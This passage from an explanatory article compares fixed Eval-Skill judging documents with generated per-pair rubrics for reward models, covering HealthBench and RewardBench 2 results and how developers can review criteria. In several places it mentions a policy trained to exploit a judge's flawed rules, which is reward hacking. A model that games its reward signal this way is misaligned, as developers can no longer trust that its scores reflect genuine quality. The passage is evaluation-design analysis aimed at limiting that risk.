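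The gains were also small on medical conversations from HealthBench, where Qwen3-8B improved from 53.5 to 54.3 per cent even though the document came from HealthBench cases. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, as in a GRPO group, and the judge may have lacked the medical knowledge to tell them apart. Eval-Skill usually did better than the judge alone at choosing among eight responses. Yue and colleagues did not test it as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how well it would work against a policy trained to exploit it.

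### Reading the criteria before and after

RewardBench 2 needs five Eval-Skill documents, but training with pair-specific rubrics on 1,500 prompts, with groups of 16 responses and one anchor per group, would produce 22,500 rubrics in a single pass. Nobody would read them all, and the developer could inspect them only after the judge had written them. If one rubric in 100 contained a harmful criterion, a reviewer who read 100 at random and recognised every harmful criterion in them would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

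A person can read an Eval-Skill document in a few minutes and object to it before training. The factuality document, for example, tells the judge to treat "implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations". That could penalise true but little-known facts, and a policy trained on the verdicts might learn to leave out details. The developer can change the sentence and rerun the labelled cases. To correct the same tendency in generated rubrics, the developer would have to change the model that writes them, without knowing how each future rubric will turn out.

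A bad rule in a fixed document also does more harm than a bad criterion in a pair-specific rubric, because it affects every comparison that meets its condition instead of just one. The policy then repeatedly gets the same wrong signal, which makes the rule easier to exploit. This makes the advance review more important and is a reason to keep testing the document on responses from the current policy.

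Reading the document also doesn't show how the judge will apply it. The rule about unsupported specifics leaves the judge to decide what is implausible, just as Auto-Rubric's criterion on compliance left the judge to notice a wrong return type. A generated rubric records some of those decisions. Eval-Skill's workflow requires a written justification for each response, which a reviewer can sample in the same way. However, RightDiff's results show that a correct verdict can come with the wrong reasons. Some judges don't reliably follow the document at all. Yue and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer using that model could approve every rule and still not know how it reaches its verdicts.
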